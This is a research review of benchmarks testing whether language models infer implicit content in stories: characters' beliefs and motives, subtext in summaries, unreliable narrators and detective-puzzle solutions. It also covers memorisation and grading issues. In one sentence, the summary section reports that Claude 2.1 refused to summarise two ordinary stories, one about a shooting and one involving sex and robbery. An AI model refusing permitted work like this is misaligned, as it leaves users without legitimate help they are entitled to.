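A model can answer correctly without having tracked what each character knows. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) therefore had models write out the beliefs of every character in 895 short stories. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. Bob still believes the ball is in the box, and he should also believe that Alice thinks so. A model may get the first belief right, and correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but get the second wrong.

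The models first extracted beliefs, including intentions and emotions, and then labelled a set of beliefs they were given. The labels included whether a belief is true, who has access to the information, and whether the text states the belief or only implies it.

| Model | Extracting beliefs, F1 | Who has access, % | Stated or implied, % | Questions about the story, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 66.9 | 89.0 | 80.7 |
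| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Mistral Large | 53.5 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 71.3 |

Models extracted plain facts more reliably than characters' beliefs, and access to information was among the hardest labels for all of them. Extraction was also often worse for stories that depend on hints or non-literal language, where the reader has to infer what a speaker wants. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent. Gemma, by contrast, had the second-best extraction score but the worst score on the questions.

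The extraction scores are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, and it had scored an F1 of only 72.9 against human annotations of 21 other stories. So a model could list a character's beliefs much as a person would and still lose points where the key differs. The choice of judge affects the scores even more. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, F1 scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking changed little. The main results include no human score, so they don't show whether people would find the task easy.

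The mismatch between answers and belief records depends less on these numbers. It supports Yang and colleagues' concern that models sometimes lose track of who knows what, and it also shows that a correct answer can hide the error.

### Recognising a motive and thinking of one

All the motive questions in MotiveBench and MultivationBench come with a list of possible answers, so the model never has to come up with the right explanation itself, which is a large part of abductive inference. A reader who would never have suspected that Tom was avoiding Nina may well choose that motive from a list.

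The options can also give away the answer. In the question about Emily Carter, the right option mentions "high standards", and the passage describes the conference's "rigorous standards and high expectations", so a model could pick it by matching words. One check would be to show models the options without the scenario, as Fu did for detective novels. If they still scored well above 17%, the wording of the options would explain part of their success. Another check would be to ask for the motive before showing the options.

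Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison for next actions. They removed the two options, let the models answer freely, and had GPT-5 decide which option each answer matched. The scores stayed close to those for multiple choice, so the options neither helped nor distracted the models much. But it's easier to think of something Mark might do in a park than a hidden motive, and the scoring left out the 7% of answers that matched neither option, so the result may not carry over to motives.

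If models answered freely, graders would have to decide which motives to accept. In fiction, the author can settle a character's motive, but the text may support another one equally well. Real people sometimes don't know why they did something, or give a reason that flatters them. Even with fixed options, each MotiveBench annotator had six points to divide among them, and could give four to Carter's fear of falling short and two to her wish to advance knowledge. Yong and colleagues used the totals to choose a single right answer, which doesn't show how close the alternatives were.

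They could instead ask a model to divide the same six points and compare its division with the annotators'. A model that put all six points on the fear of falling short would lose some credit if the annotators thought Carter had mixed motives, and a model that narrowly preferred the second-best motive would lose less than one that chose an absurd motive. Chung and colleagues warn against using their test to judge real people's motives in areas such as hiring or policing, and say that any such inference is an uncertain hypothesis. A list of motives with probabilities would also at least show the reader how uncertain the inference is.

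## Summaries of unpublished stories, judged by their authors

A story's author knows what each character was meant to want, and so can tell whether a model has inferred it. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had three language models summarise 25 short stories by nine writers, then asked each writer to judge the summaries of their own work. GPT-4 got the highest ratings but received full marks only about half the time. The models struggled with subtext, the meaning a story conveys without stating it, and also made plain mistakes.

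All three models date from 2023 and are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones.

### Why the stories had to be unpublished

Critics have written so much about famous books that a model can repeat their interpretations from its training data. A model that explains that *Animal Farm* is about Stalin, for example, has probably not inferred this from the story. Models can also repeat plots from their training data, including the solutions to published mysteries.

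Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, give an idea of how much a model can remember. They had nine models summarise 150 out-of-copyright novels, sometimes with the full text and sometimes with only the title and author. When the models had the full text, 95% of the summary sentences matched at least one chapter, compared with 77% when they had only the title and author. Memory can also mislead a model. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a summary of *The Man in the High Castle* that DeepSeek-R1 seems to have based on the television series instead of the novel.

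The nine writers had never put their stories online. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published other work. To check that the stories were unfamiliar, Subbiah and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A small Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 1.3 on the opening chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* and between 9.2 and 21.6 on the new stories.

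### The writers' ratings

The prompt asked for a summary of about 400 words that included "some analysis of the story", so discussing themes and hidden meanings fit the task. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 processed each story whole, but Llama 2 had to summarise the longer ones in pieces and merge the results. Claude refused to summarise two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery.

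The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on coverage (whether it includes the important plot points), faithfulness (whether its details are right), coherence (whether it reads well), and analysis (whether it includes anything correct about the themes). The table gives the average rating, with the share of summaries that received a 4 in brackets.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coherence | Analysis |
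|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.48 (56%) | 3.12 (44%) | 3.52 (60%) | 3.40 (56%) |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.17 (39%) | 2.65 (30%) | 3.41 (59%) | 3.26 (43%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.40 (12%) | 1.92 (8%) | 3.08 (32%) | 2.76 (20%) |

Every model's lowest rating is for faithfulness, below even analysis. This would be surprising if models were good at restating a text and bad at interpreting it, but the scale is stricter for faithfulness. A summary earns a 4 for faithfulness only if everything in it is correct, while it can earn a 4 for analysis by touching on some of what the writer hoped to communicate.

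Subbiah and colleagues conclude that all three models make faithfulness mistakes in more than half of their summaries. That count may be too high, because it includes summaries rated 3, which the form describes as "mostly accurate but some details aren't clear". But when the writers later marked individual errors, they found an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors per summary even among those they had rated 4, so the ratings are a rough guide at best.

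### Mistakes of fact and missed subtext

The marked errors are more informative. Seven of the writers went through 69 summaries, highlighted each error and assigned it to a category. These are the main ones:

| Error | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a character feels or thinks | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Why something happened | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| What a character did | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| Who a character is | 2 | 1 | 15 |
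| Where or when | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Interpretation the story doesn't support | 18 | 16 | 70 |
| Important point put too vaguely | 15 | 19 | 30 |

Most of Llama's factual errors concern who somebody is or what they did. Some are simple mistakes from reading the stories in pieces, such as sometimes merging two characters or splitting one in two. GPT-4 and Claude made far fewer mistakes of this kind. Of their 42 factual errors, 24 concern feelings or causes, which stories often leave implicit.

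The categories don't cleanly separate explicit from implicit content, though. In one story, a narrator on a mountain summit says, "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator dies there, but a summary said that the narrator decided to stay. That counts as an error about an action, although the model missed an implied death. In another story, the narrator thinks that Arkady looks nice and feels warm in the cheeks. Claude didn't recognize these as signs of attraction and misidentified whom the narrator was attracted to.

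GPT-4 offered its own interpretations of the stories. Some were good enough that one writer said of a summary, "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done!" Others had no basis in the story, and these slightly outnumbered GPT-4's factual errors.

No human reader summarised the stories, so we can't tell how well a person would have done. Some of the "missed" subtext may not be in the stories at all, since authors can overrate their own hints. The writers also knew that a model had written every summary, which may have made them harsher or more easily impressed. Including a few unlabelled summaries by other writers would have provided a human comparison and helped reduce any bias from knowing the source.

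### Narrators who should not be believed

Subbiah and colleagues single out unreliable narrators, whose accounts differ from what the reader is meant to understand. The narrator of one story calls himself practical and logical, then divides the world into two kinds of people, himself and his brother Jack. He says he wants a small, normal life, but later he meets a girl and says she is just like him and loves travelling. According to GPT-4's summary, both want a simple life.

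GPT-4 probably inferred that she wants a simple life because the narrator wants one and says she is like him. But his word is the only evidence that they are alike, and her love of travelling, if anything, suggests otherwise. A reader has to distinguish what the narrator claims from what is probably true. GPT-4 treated the claim as fact, much as the models in the gap-filling experiment recorded Robin's polite lie about an outfit as her real opinion.

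The scores are weaker evidence than this example. Averaged over the four scales, GPT-4's rating fell from 3.45 for the 15 stories with reliable narrators to 3.28 for the ten with unreliable ones. Claude's fell from 3.29 to 2.89 and Llama's from 2.60 to 2.45. These differences are small, and the paper gives no significance test for them. GPT-4 also scored 0.32 higher on stories with flashbacks than on stories told in order. That difference is larger than its drop for unreliable narrators, and the researchers had expected the opposite. With 25 stories, either difference could be chance.

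A larger test has the same trouble telling difficulty from noise. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, had people with a background in English literature label 817 short first-person texts, from fiction excerpts to hotel reviews. They counted only narrators who mislead without meaning to. Models had to do three things, and the best F1 for each was:

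- 0.64 for noticing signs of doubt, such as hedging or admitted forgetfulness
- 0.36 for noticing that another character contradicts the narrator, or that the narrator was unreliable in the past and hasn't changed
- 0.31 for matching the narrator to a type, such as the naïf who doesn't understand the situation or the madman

Brei and colleagues attribute the decline to the more abstract inferences that the later tasks require. That is plausible, but the number of possible answers also rises from two to three to five, which would lower the scores anyway. A model can also do fairly well on the easiest task by picking out phrases like "I think" and "maybe", without working out whether the narrator is wrong about anything. The only reasoning model they tested, o3-mini, scored below Llama 3.3 70B's best result on all three tasks, though both models are now old.

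### Whole novels, checked claim by claim

The short-story ratings can't show how accurately models restate explicit content, because a single faithfulness score covers a whole summary. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) checked summaries one claim at a time in *FABLES*. They hired 14 people who had already read, for pleasure, novels published in 2023 or 2024. Five models each summarised 26 of these books, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim and, where they could, quoted the passage that supported or contradicted it. The table shows the results in percent.

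| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

Kim and colleagues then examined 205 unfaithful claims, leaving out 42 whose labels needed more explanation. About 39% misstated the condition of a character or relationship, and 32% misstated an event. Another 11% were about causes, 11% were broad statements about the book, and the remaining 7.5% were about characters' thoughts and feelings.

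They also recorded how a reader could tell that each claim was false. The text directly contradicts 36.8% of the claims. For example, one summary said that a woman had a "brief affair" with a man, but the book states that they are married. For another 50.2%, the reader had to reason indirectly. One summary said that a character named Dean stirred up tension with a palace server, but according to the reader, the encounter only shows somebody being protective, and nothing in the book suggests tension. The remaining claims were matters of opinion or needed information from outside the book.

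The 50.2% figure describes the reasoning needed to check a claim, not how the model came to make it, so it doesn't show that models fail mainly on implicit content. A model may have invented the tension without attempting any inference. Also, no one sorted the faithful claims in the same way. If half of those also needed indirect reasoning to confirm, implicit content would be no harder for models than explicit content.

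The figures allow a rough estimate for explicit content. Unfaithful claims make up 7.8% of the total. If 36.8% of them contradict a direct statement, that is about 3% of all claims, or roughly 90 claims across the 130 summaries. So the common assumption that models restate explicit content well is mostly right for individual claims, even for the models of early 2024. It is less true of whole summaries, since only five of the 130 were entirely faithful.

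Accuracy also doesn't measure what a summary leaves out. Readers complained of important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries left out events that the readers thought essential. Claude 3 Opus also gave too much weight to the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries.

### Model judges and the writers

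Using a model as the judge would make such studies much cheaper, since paying the readers of the 26 novels cost $5,200. Subbiah and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude the same four questions the writers had answered. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the writers' at 0.46 for coverage, 0.37 for faithfulness, 0.21 for analysis and 0.18 for coherence. Claude's ratings did not correlate significantly with the writers' on any scale. Claude gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%.

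Model judges did poorly on the novels too. Claude 3 Opus, with an entire book in its prompt, had an F1 of only 0.58 at identifying unfaithful claims, and GPT-4 Turbo had 0.39. Detecting such errors still seems hard. *LongNovel* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on finding errors in summaries of long fiction, and describes the task as challenging for current models.

Judging is difficult partly because the judge has to understand the text itself. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) collects 236 questions about language and literature from experts, who also wrote the ideal answers. In one question, Rob is wearing a bright blue shirt and gives Jane a gardener's phone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he says that he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS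 120B's explanation relied on a vinyl record that nobody mentions. The judge Qwen3 14B gave this answer full marks, although it had been given the ideal answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, gave it zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked 17 models almost exactly as the human experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Its scores for a given model on a given question agreed less well with theirs, at 0.62, possibly in part because Sol and the experts graded different answers. A strong judge may therefore be good enough for comparing models but risky for judging whether a model understood a particular story.

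### What newer models do

The newer studies suggest the gap has narrowed but not closed. None of them has authors judge summaries of their own unpublished stories, so they address only parts of the question.

People still have an advantage in summarizing in general. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Crowd workers, who didn't know which was which, ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude scored slightly higher on coherence. The models were especially likely to make factual errors in claims that required reasoning or combining information. The sources ranged well beyond fiction, so this is evidence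 about restating and combining content more than about subtext.

Newer models seem to leave out less of a novel. In the experiment by Hicke and colleagues, GPT-5.4's summaries skipped 17% of the chapters and Wikipedia's skipped 22%, though GPT-5.4's were also somewhat longer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still devoted more of their summaries to the later chapters than people did. Across the nine models, this tendency was stronger when they had the full text than when they worked from memory.

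In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested subtext by having language models write allegories of 27 historical events, without naming the events or anyone involved, and then asking other models to interpret them. The table shows the percentage of the time each model identified the event, by the role the prompt gave it.

| Model | "Deep reader" | Literary critic | Historian, told to look for historical links |
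|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 | 62 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 45 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 26 | 63 |

GPT-5 could evidently decode nearly all of these stories, but it often didn't mention the historical event unless the prompt told it what kind of meaning to look for. The difference is like that between asking why Mara went to the shop and asking for a summary. Omitting the event isn't necessarily a failure, because a critic can interpret a story well without naming one. But a reader who doesn't suspect an allegory won't know to ask about it. The stories were also synthetic, and no people took the test, so it's unclear whether 45% is low.

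In a card game from the same study, two models received the same set of stories and could refer to them in clues that their opponents wouldn't understand. When the models weren't told that another player knew the stories, GPT-5's reasoning showed that it had worked this out only about 10% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's only about 5%. When they were told, their reasoning showed this awareness over 90% of the time.

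In the most recent results, from Foster and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 (2026) earned 72% of the available marks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 64% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60%. Literary analysis averaged only 35% across all 17 models, but that average includes small models and two with no training in answering questions, so it doesn't show how well Claude reads literature. Some of the questions contain a false premise. One quotes Othello's declaration that he loves Desdemona and asks how it shows his jealousy, although he has no suspicions at that point in the play. Another gives Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot and asks for an analysis. The experts wanted models to explain how the new style changes the meaning and turns the speech into a parody, and they gave every model zero. This is a single question with a demanding answer key, but memorised criticism of *Hamlet* was evidently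 not enough to answer it.

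## Detective cases: finding the solution from clues

Detective puzzles have produced the strongest evidence so far that language models can recover hidden events. To be solvable, a puzzle must give readers enough evidence to infer the solution. The writers who judged summaries of their own stories knew what they had meant, but not whether their readers had that evidence. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) gave models eleven cases from a detective game whose texts are not online. The best models of 2025 scored higher overall than all five students who played the same cases. That is a large change from 2023, when GPT-4 did worse than the average person on much shorter puzzles.

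### Mysteries that were already online

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) collects 191 short mysteries from the website 5 Minute Mystery. They average 1,200 words, and nearly all offer four or five possible answers, usually suspects. The site has recorded about 2,000 first attempts at each puzzle, an unusually large human baseline. People choose the right answer 47% of the time on average, and the ten best solvers do so 80% to 90% of the time. Random guessing would be right 24% of the time. The table shows the models' scores in percent.

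| Model | Immediate answer | Step by step | With the author's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the better of two versions) | 26 | 29 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 38 | 83 |

GPT-4 could usually pick the culprit once it had the puzzle author's explanation, so its main difficulty was working out that explanation. Even the best human solvers miss 10% to 20% of the puzzles, so Del and Fishel suspect that some are badly defined. This may partly explain the errors GPT-4 still made with the explanation.

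These scores are well out of date. Salimi gave 50 of the puzzles to newer models in 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 73% right. But the puzzles have been on the web for years, so recent models' training data may include some of them, perhaps with their solutions.

The same problem is worse with famous novels. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked models to name the culprit in out-of-copyright mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie. GPT-4-turbo was right 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 82.7%. Models in the GPT-4 family are unlikely to have solved so many novels by inference, since GPT-4 solved only 38% of the five-minute puzzles. Gupta accepts that the models had probably memorised the culprits. The paper also doesn't mention removing the final chapters, so the models may have read the scene in which the detective explicitly names the culprit.

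To test for memory, Gupta changed the characters' names. One version swapped them all, and others used names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood. Suppose a model has stored only that James Windibank is the culprit in Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity". If Windibank now has another name, the model should get the answer wrong. Accuracy did fall when Gupta swapped the names, but Leelawat and Griffin put the fall at only 1% to 3%. (The effect of famous names is unclear, because Gupta's abstract describes them as especially harmful while the results describe accuracy as rising again with them.)

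The small drop suggests that the models weren't just reciting a stored name, but they may still have remembered the plot. In the original story, Windibank courts his stepdaughter in disguise to keep her income. A model that recognises the story can recall that the stepfather did it, then find his new name in the text. A better test would rewrite a few clues to incriminate someone else, because a model that relied on memory would still accuse the stepfather.

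### Eleven cases from a tabletop game

Watson & Holmes is a game sold on paper. Each case opens with an introduction of about 600 words, such as a client's visit to Sherlock Holmes. Players then visit around 15 locations and at each read a card of roughly 160 words that may contain clues. Because the publisher doesn't distribute the case texts digitally, Leelawat and Griffin think it unlikely that any model had trained on them.

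In the original game, players compete for locations and decide when to risk an answer. Leelawat and Griffin removed this strategic part and showed the questions at the start. A student or model answered every question after reading the introduction, then chose a location, read its card, and answered every question again, repeating these steps until no cards were left. The experimenters dropped cases that depend on pictures or special rules and set one aside for practice. The remaining eleven cases average 2,900 words and have 37 questions in total. Students and models had to write their own answers, without a list of suspects.

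The game's tutorial case, which is free online, shows the kind of inference involved. One question is exactly how John Bont died. He had foam around his mouth and a puncture wound in his chest, under a small red stain on his shirt. Somebody had recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine is so bitter that he would have noticed it in food or tea. A reader has to combine these clues to work out that somebody injected him with strychnine.

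### Grading the answers

An answer earned 3 points if all its elements were present and correct, 2 if most were, 1 if only some were, and 0 if none were. For John Bont, "somebody poisoned him" would presumably earn less than "somebody injected him with strychnine".

GPT-4.1 graded the answers. For each question, it first wrote a detailed rubric based on the game's answer and sample answers that the experimenters had already marked. To check its grading, five people independently graded a set of test answers. GPT-4.1 gave the same grade as a human marker 87.4% of the time, nearly as often as the human markers agreed with one another (88.6%). However, Leelawat and Griffin wrote the test answers themselves, and real answers from a fluent model may be harder to grade. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, and OpenAI's models took the top five places, but the paper describes no check for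 whether the grader favoured them.

Leelawat and Griffin calculated three scores. The final score is the average grade after the last card. The progressive score averages the grades from every stage of the case, so it rewards finding the solution early. The overall score is the mean of the two.

| Player | Final | Progressive | Overall | Estimated human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 2.46 | 1.81 | 2.14 | 99 |
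| GPT-5 | 2.41 | 1.79 | 2.10 | 98 |
| Best student | 2.30 | 1.29 | 1.80 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.14 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 88 |
| o1 | 1.97 | 1.35 | 1.66 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.86 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 53 |
| Average student | 1.83 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.32 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 15 |
| Weakest student | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 4 |

No player can get an overall score of 3, because most questions depend on clues from several cards. The best results that any person or model achieved on each question average 2.45, so a perfect player could score at least that much.

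### A percentile from five students

The human group consisted of five computer science undergraduates at University College London. To convert a model's score into a percentile, Leelawat and Griffin assumed that human scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and fitted one to the students' overall scores. The curve has a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. GPT-5's score of 2.10 is a little over two standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 98% of the distribution.

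None of the students scored close to 2.10, so the 98% depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Leelawat and Griffin estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the students, the questions and the models' runs. The 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from the 86th to the 100th percentile. For GPT-4.1 it runs from 0 to the 91st, so the finding that GPT-4.1 matches the average person is close to meaningless. The firmer result is that GPT-5 and o3-pro beat all five students.

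Their lead shrinks once everyone has all the evidence. GPT-5's final score was 2.41 and the best student's was 2.30, and a different set of questions could easily reverse that order. Fitting the same kind of curve to the final scores would put GPT-5 at about the 92nd percentile. Much of its advantage therefore comes from solving cases early, and someone who gives a model a complete case file may care more about the final score.

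The students may also have been able to do better. They typically spent about an hour on a case. A student who took 75 minutes instead of 50 scored about 0.60 points higher on average, though five students are too few to show that the extra time was the reason. Leelawat and Griffin paid the highest scorer on each case double, and suspect this discouraged students who saw little chance of winning.

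### Progress during 2025

Leelawat and Griffin conclude that models rose from the lowest quarter of the human range to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. They attribute roughly half of the gain to steady improvement between releases and half to a jump when reasoning models arrived.

Reasoning models took all the top places, but the timing depends on which models you compare. According to the paper's list, o1 came out in September 2024, and its score is already at the 77th percentile. Training a model to reason wasn't enough on its own to put it ahead of models without that training. The small reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-5 mini scored 0.62 and 1.30, both below GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model.

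The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so these scores are a low estimate of what models can do now. Leelawat and Griffin expected the best models to reach the test's ceiling by the end of 2026.

### Early guesses and long cases

GPT-5 was ahead of the average student before it had visited any location. Its lead grew through the middle of a case and narrowed slightly at the end. After the introduction, its lead was largest on questions that required more inductive reasoning (generalising from past experience). Leelawat and Griffin describe its early answers as bold leaps based on several slight clues that the students had missed.

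This may reflect real skill at combining weak evidence, but GPT-5 may also have guessed from its knowledge of how such stories usually go. Models were told to guess when unsure, a lucky guess earned as many points as a careful inference, and a wrong answer was penalized no more than a blank one. The students may not have realized how much the early answers counted, since Leelawat and Griffin suggest that more feedback after the practice case could have helped them. The link with induction is also uncertain because GPT-5 itself rated how much induction each question required.

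Both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did worse relative to the students on longer cases, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words. This fits the poor results on the larger intelligence files. But with only eleven cases, the cause may be something other than length, such as more complicated plots in the longer cases. Del and Fishel found no link between the length of a puzzle and whether GPT-4 solved it.

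The design may also have made it easier for models to revise their answers. At each stage, the program sent a new prompt with all the cards so far but none of the model's earlier answers. In one of Salimi's tests, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns, and their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. They rarely revised their first guess. The models ran with built-in reasoning off or at a minimum, so the test may understate what reasoning models can do. Still, working through a case file with a chatbot is more like Salimi's test, because the chatbot's earlier answers stay in the conversation.

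### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Yuan, He and colleagues (2025) found in *TURNABOUTLLM* that longer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers, although the opposite might be expected if reasoning models are better at solving detective cases.

One test comes from *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*, video games in which the player catches witnesses in contradictions. Each of the 306 problems describes the characters and lists an average of 21 pieces of evidence and six statements. The model has to find a piece of evidence and a statement that can't both be true. In one easy example, a witness says the shots were fired when it was "almost Christmas", but the evidence shows they were fired just after midnight on 25 December.

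DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the twelve models, at 45.7%, and the paper gives no human score. To check whether models had memorised the plots, Yuan and colleagues removed the descriptions of the characters and evidence and left only their names. Four models then averaged about 15%, far below their normal scores but well above the roughly 1% expected from random guessing. Yuan and colleagues think the models were guessing from suggestive names, and the models' written reasoning supports this. But the descriptions might have reminded a model of a scene it had seen in training, so removing them could also hide memorisation.

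All the models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. Salimi reports a similar pattern across many abductive tests. The extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors. A hard problem makes a model reason for longer and also makes it more likely to fail, so longer reasoning would accompany errors even if it helped. To separate the effects of difficulty and reasoning length, experimenters would have to run the same problem several times with different limits on the reasoning.

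The comparison between models, however, suggests that reasoning can help, because DeepSeek-R1 is itself a reasoning model. In one example, it compared several pieces of evidence before it found the right pair, using about 1,400 tokens. GPT-4.1 considered one candidate, stopped after 111 tokens and got it wrong. Telling ordinary models to think step by step barely helped, and Yuan and colleagues noticed that the extra text often focused on a single pair. Reasoning seems to help when the model uses it to compare rival explanations.

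The gains on Watson & Holmes are compatible with this. Reasoning models beat the others there, but raising a given model's effort changed almost nothing. GPT-5 scored 2.10 at its normal setting and 2.11 at its high one. Prompts that asked for a discussion of the case or a critique of an earlier answer had no clear effect either. How a model has learned to reason seems to matter more than how long it reasons. The informal remark that o1 did much better on the intelligence files also fits, although it came without scores.

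TurnaboutLLM may also be stricter, because it gives no credit unless both halves of an answer are right, whereas a partly correct answer about John Bont still earns points. The 45.7% figure is for a short prompt. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 improved by about 15% when they also received the story so far, which brought the prompt to 44,000 words on average, but smaller models got worse. So a long text doesn't always hurt performance, at least when it adds information that a large model can use.

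### Naming the culprits and finding the clues

A model can name the right culprit without noticing the evidence. *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) therefore tested models on both, using two new Chinese mysteries of 120 and 134 numbered sentences. Each model had to identify the key clues and the characters who took part in the killing, without knowing how many there were. The author chose the clues before writing the stories and then made them inconspicuous.

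The table shows each model's average over five runs of the first story, in August 2026.

| Model | Key sentences found, of 12 | Correct people, of 3 | Wrong people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

Twelve sentences picked at random would include 1.2 of the key ones on average, so the models did only two or three times better than chance. The model that found the most clues named the fewest correct people, and the model that found the fewest clues named the most correct people. Five runs are too few to trust that order, but single runs of the second story also show that a model can find many clues and still name the wrong people. In one, Kimi K3 found 10 of the 20 key sentences, more than any other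 run, but named five people who were all wrong.

These results are much worse than those for Watson & Holmes, although most of the models are newer. The answer key is partly responsible. In the first story, one of the three correct answers is the narrator, who unknowingly contributed to the death. None of the 30 runs named the narrator as an answer, though several mentioned what the narrator had done, and one called the narrator an innocent tool. Those runs identified the hidden event but did not count the narrator as a participant.

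The second story has a similar problem. Of the 37 runs that Zou and Xu could score, 31 named the same three wrong people: the father, Director Huang and Jia Changgeng. Zou and Xu see this as a sign that the author's false trail works on models. But the father and Huang are correct answers for the first story's death, which the second story revisits, and the question was which individuals were "homicide participants", without specifying the death. A model could have understood the story correctly and still named both men. Jia Changgeng is a clearer mistake, since the author included many suspicious details about him to mislead the reader.

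The models also seemed to choose evidence of guilt over evidence of innocence. In the second story, one of two adjacent sentences raises suspicion and the other supplies an alibi. The models chose the suspicious sentence as a clue in 25 runs and the alibi in none. The alibi is weak, because it covers only "most of the time". But in all 30 runs on the first story, the models also left out two sentences that were meant to clear suspects. If this pattern holds in other texts, a model that summarises a police file could list the evidence against a suspect and leave out the alibi.

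Nobody knows whether people do better. Thousands of players have tried the two stories online, but Zou and Xu have not yet cleaned and published the scores.

### When the clues are enough

In the second story, a man seems to hurt his left leg in a fight and then walks with a crutch under his left arm. People should hold a crutch on the side opposite the injury, and in the author's solution he is faking. Only six of the 37 runs chose the sentence with this clue. But many people with real injuries use a crutch on the wrong side, so a careful reader might notice the detail and still not suspect him.

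Mystery writers call a story fair if the reader has a real chance of solving it. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, turn this idea into mathematics by imagining several readers. A gullible reader believes whatever the story seems to suggest. A brilliant reader makes the best possible use of the clues. A know-it-all reader also knows how such stories tend to be written. Each reader gives every suspect y a probability p(y), and the know-it-all's probabilities p\*(y) are the standard for judging the others. The measure of how uninformed a reader is, in bits, is:

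H = −Σ p\*(y) log₂ p(y)

With four equally likely suspects, every reader starts with 2 bits of surprise at the true culprit. Suppose the clues reduce this to 0.5 bits for a brilliant reader, while a false trail raises it to 2.4 bits for a gullible one. The brilliant reader is then 1.5 bits better off than someone who knows nothing, and the gullible reader is 0.4 bits worse off, so the gap between them is 1.9 bits. A story can therefore mislead one reader and inform another, but it can't strongly surprise a reader who has followed every clue correctly. An ordinary reader can enjoy both the surprise and the clues by falling for the false trail first and seeing what the clues meant afterwards.

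On this account, a solution is recoverable if the brilliant reader learns about as much from the clues as the know-it-all does. If the clues barely narrow down the suspects, the culprit's identity cannot be inferred from them and the ending is a deus ex machina. Wagner and colleagues warn that an ending can feel fair in hindsight even when nobody could have predicted it.

Models may take the same shortcut as the know-it-all reader. Wagner and colleagues had language models write short mysteries with one prominent false suspect. A simulated reader who knew about this set-up could name the culprit almost perfectly, possibly without careful attention to the clues. Language models have trained on far more detective fiction than any student has read, so some of GPT-5's head start on Watson & Holmes could come from similar knowledge of how mysteries are built. The shortcut can also lead to wrong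 answers. Human readers did worse than the simulated gullible reader on Conan Doyle's "The Man with the Twisted Lip", perhaps because they expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect.

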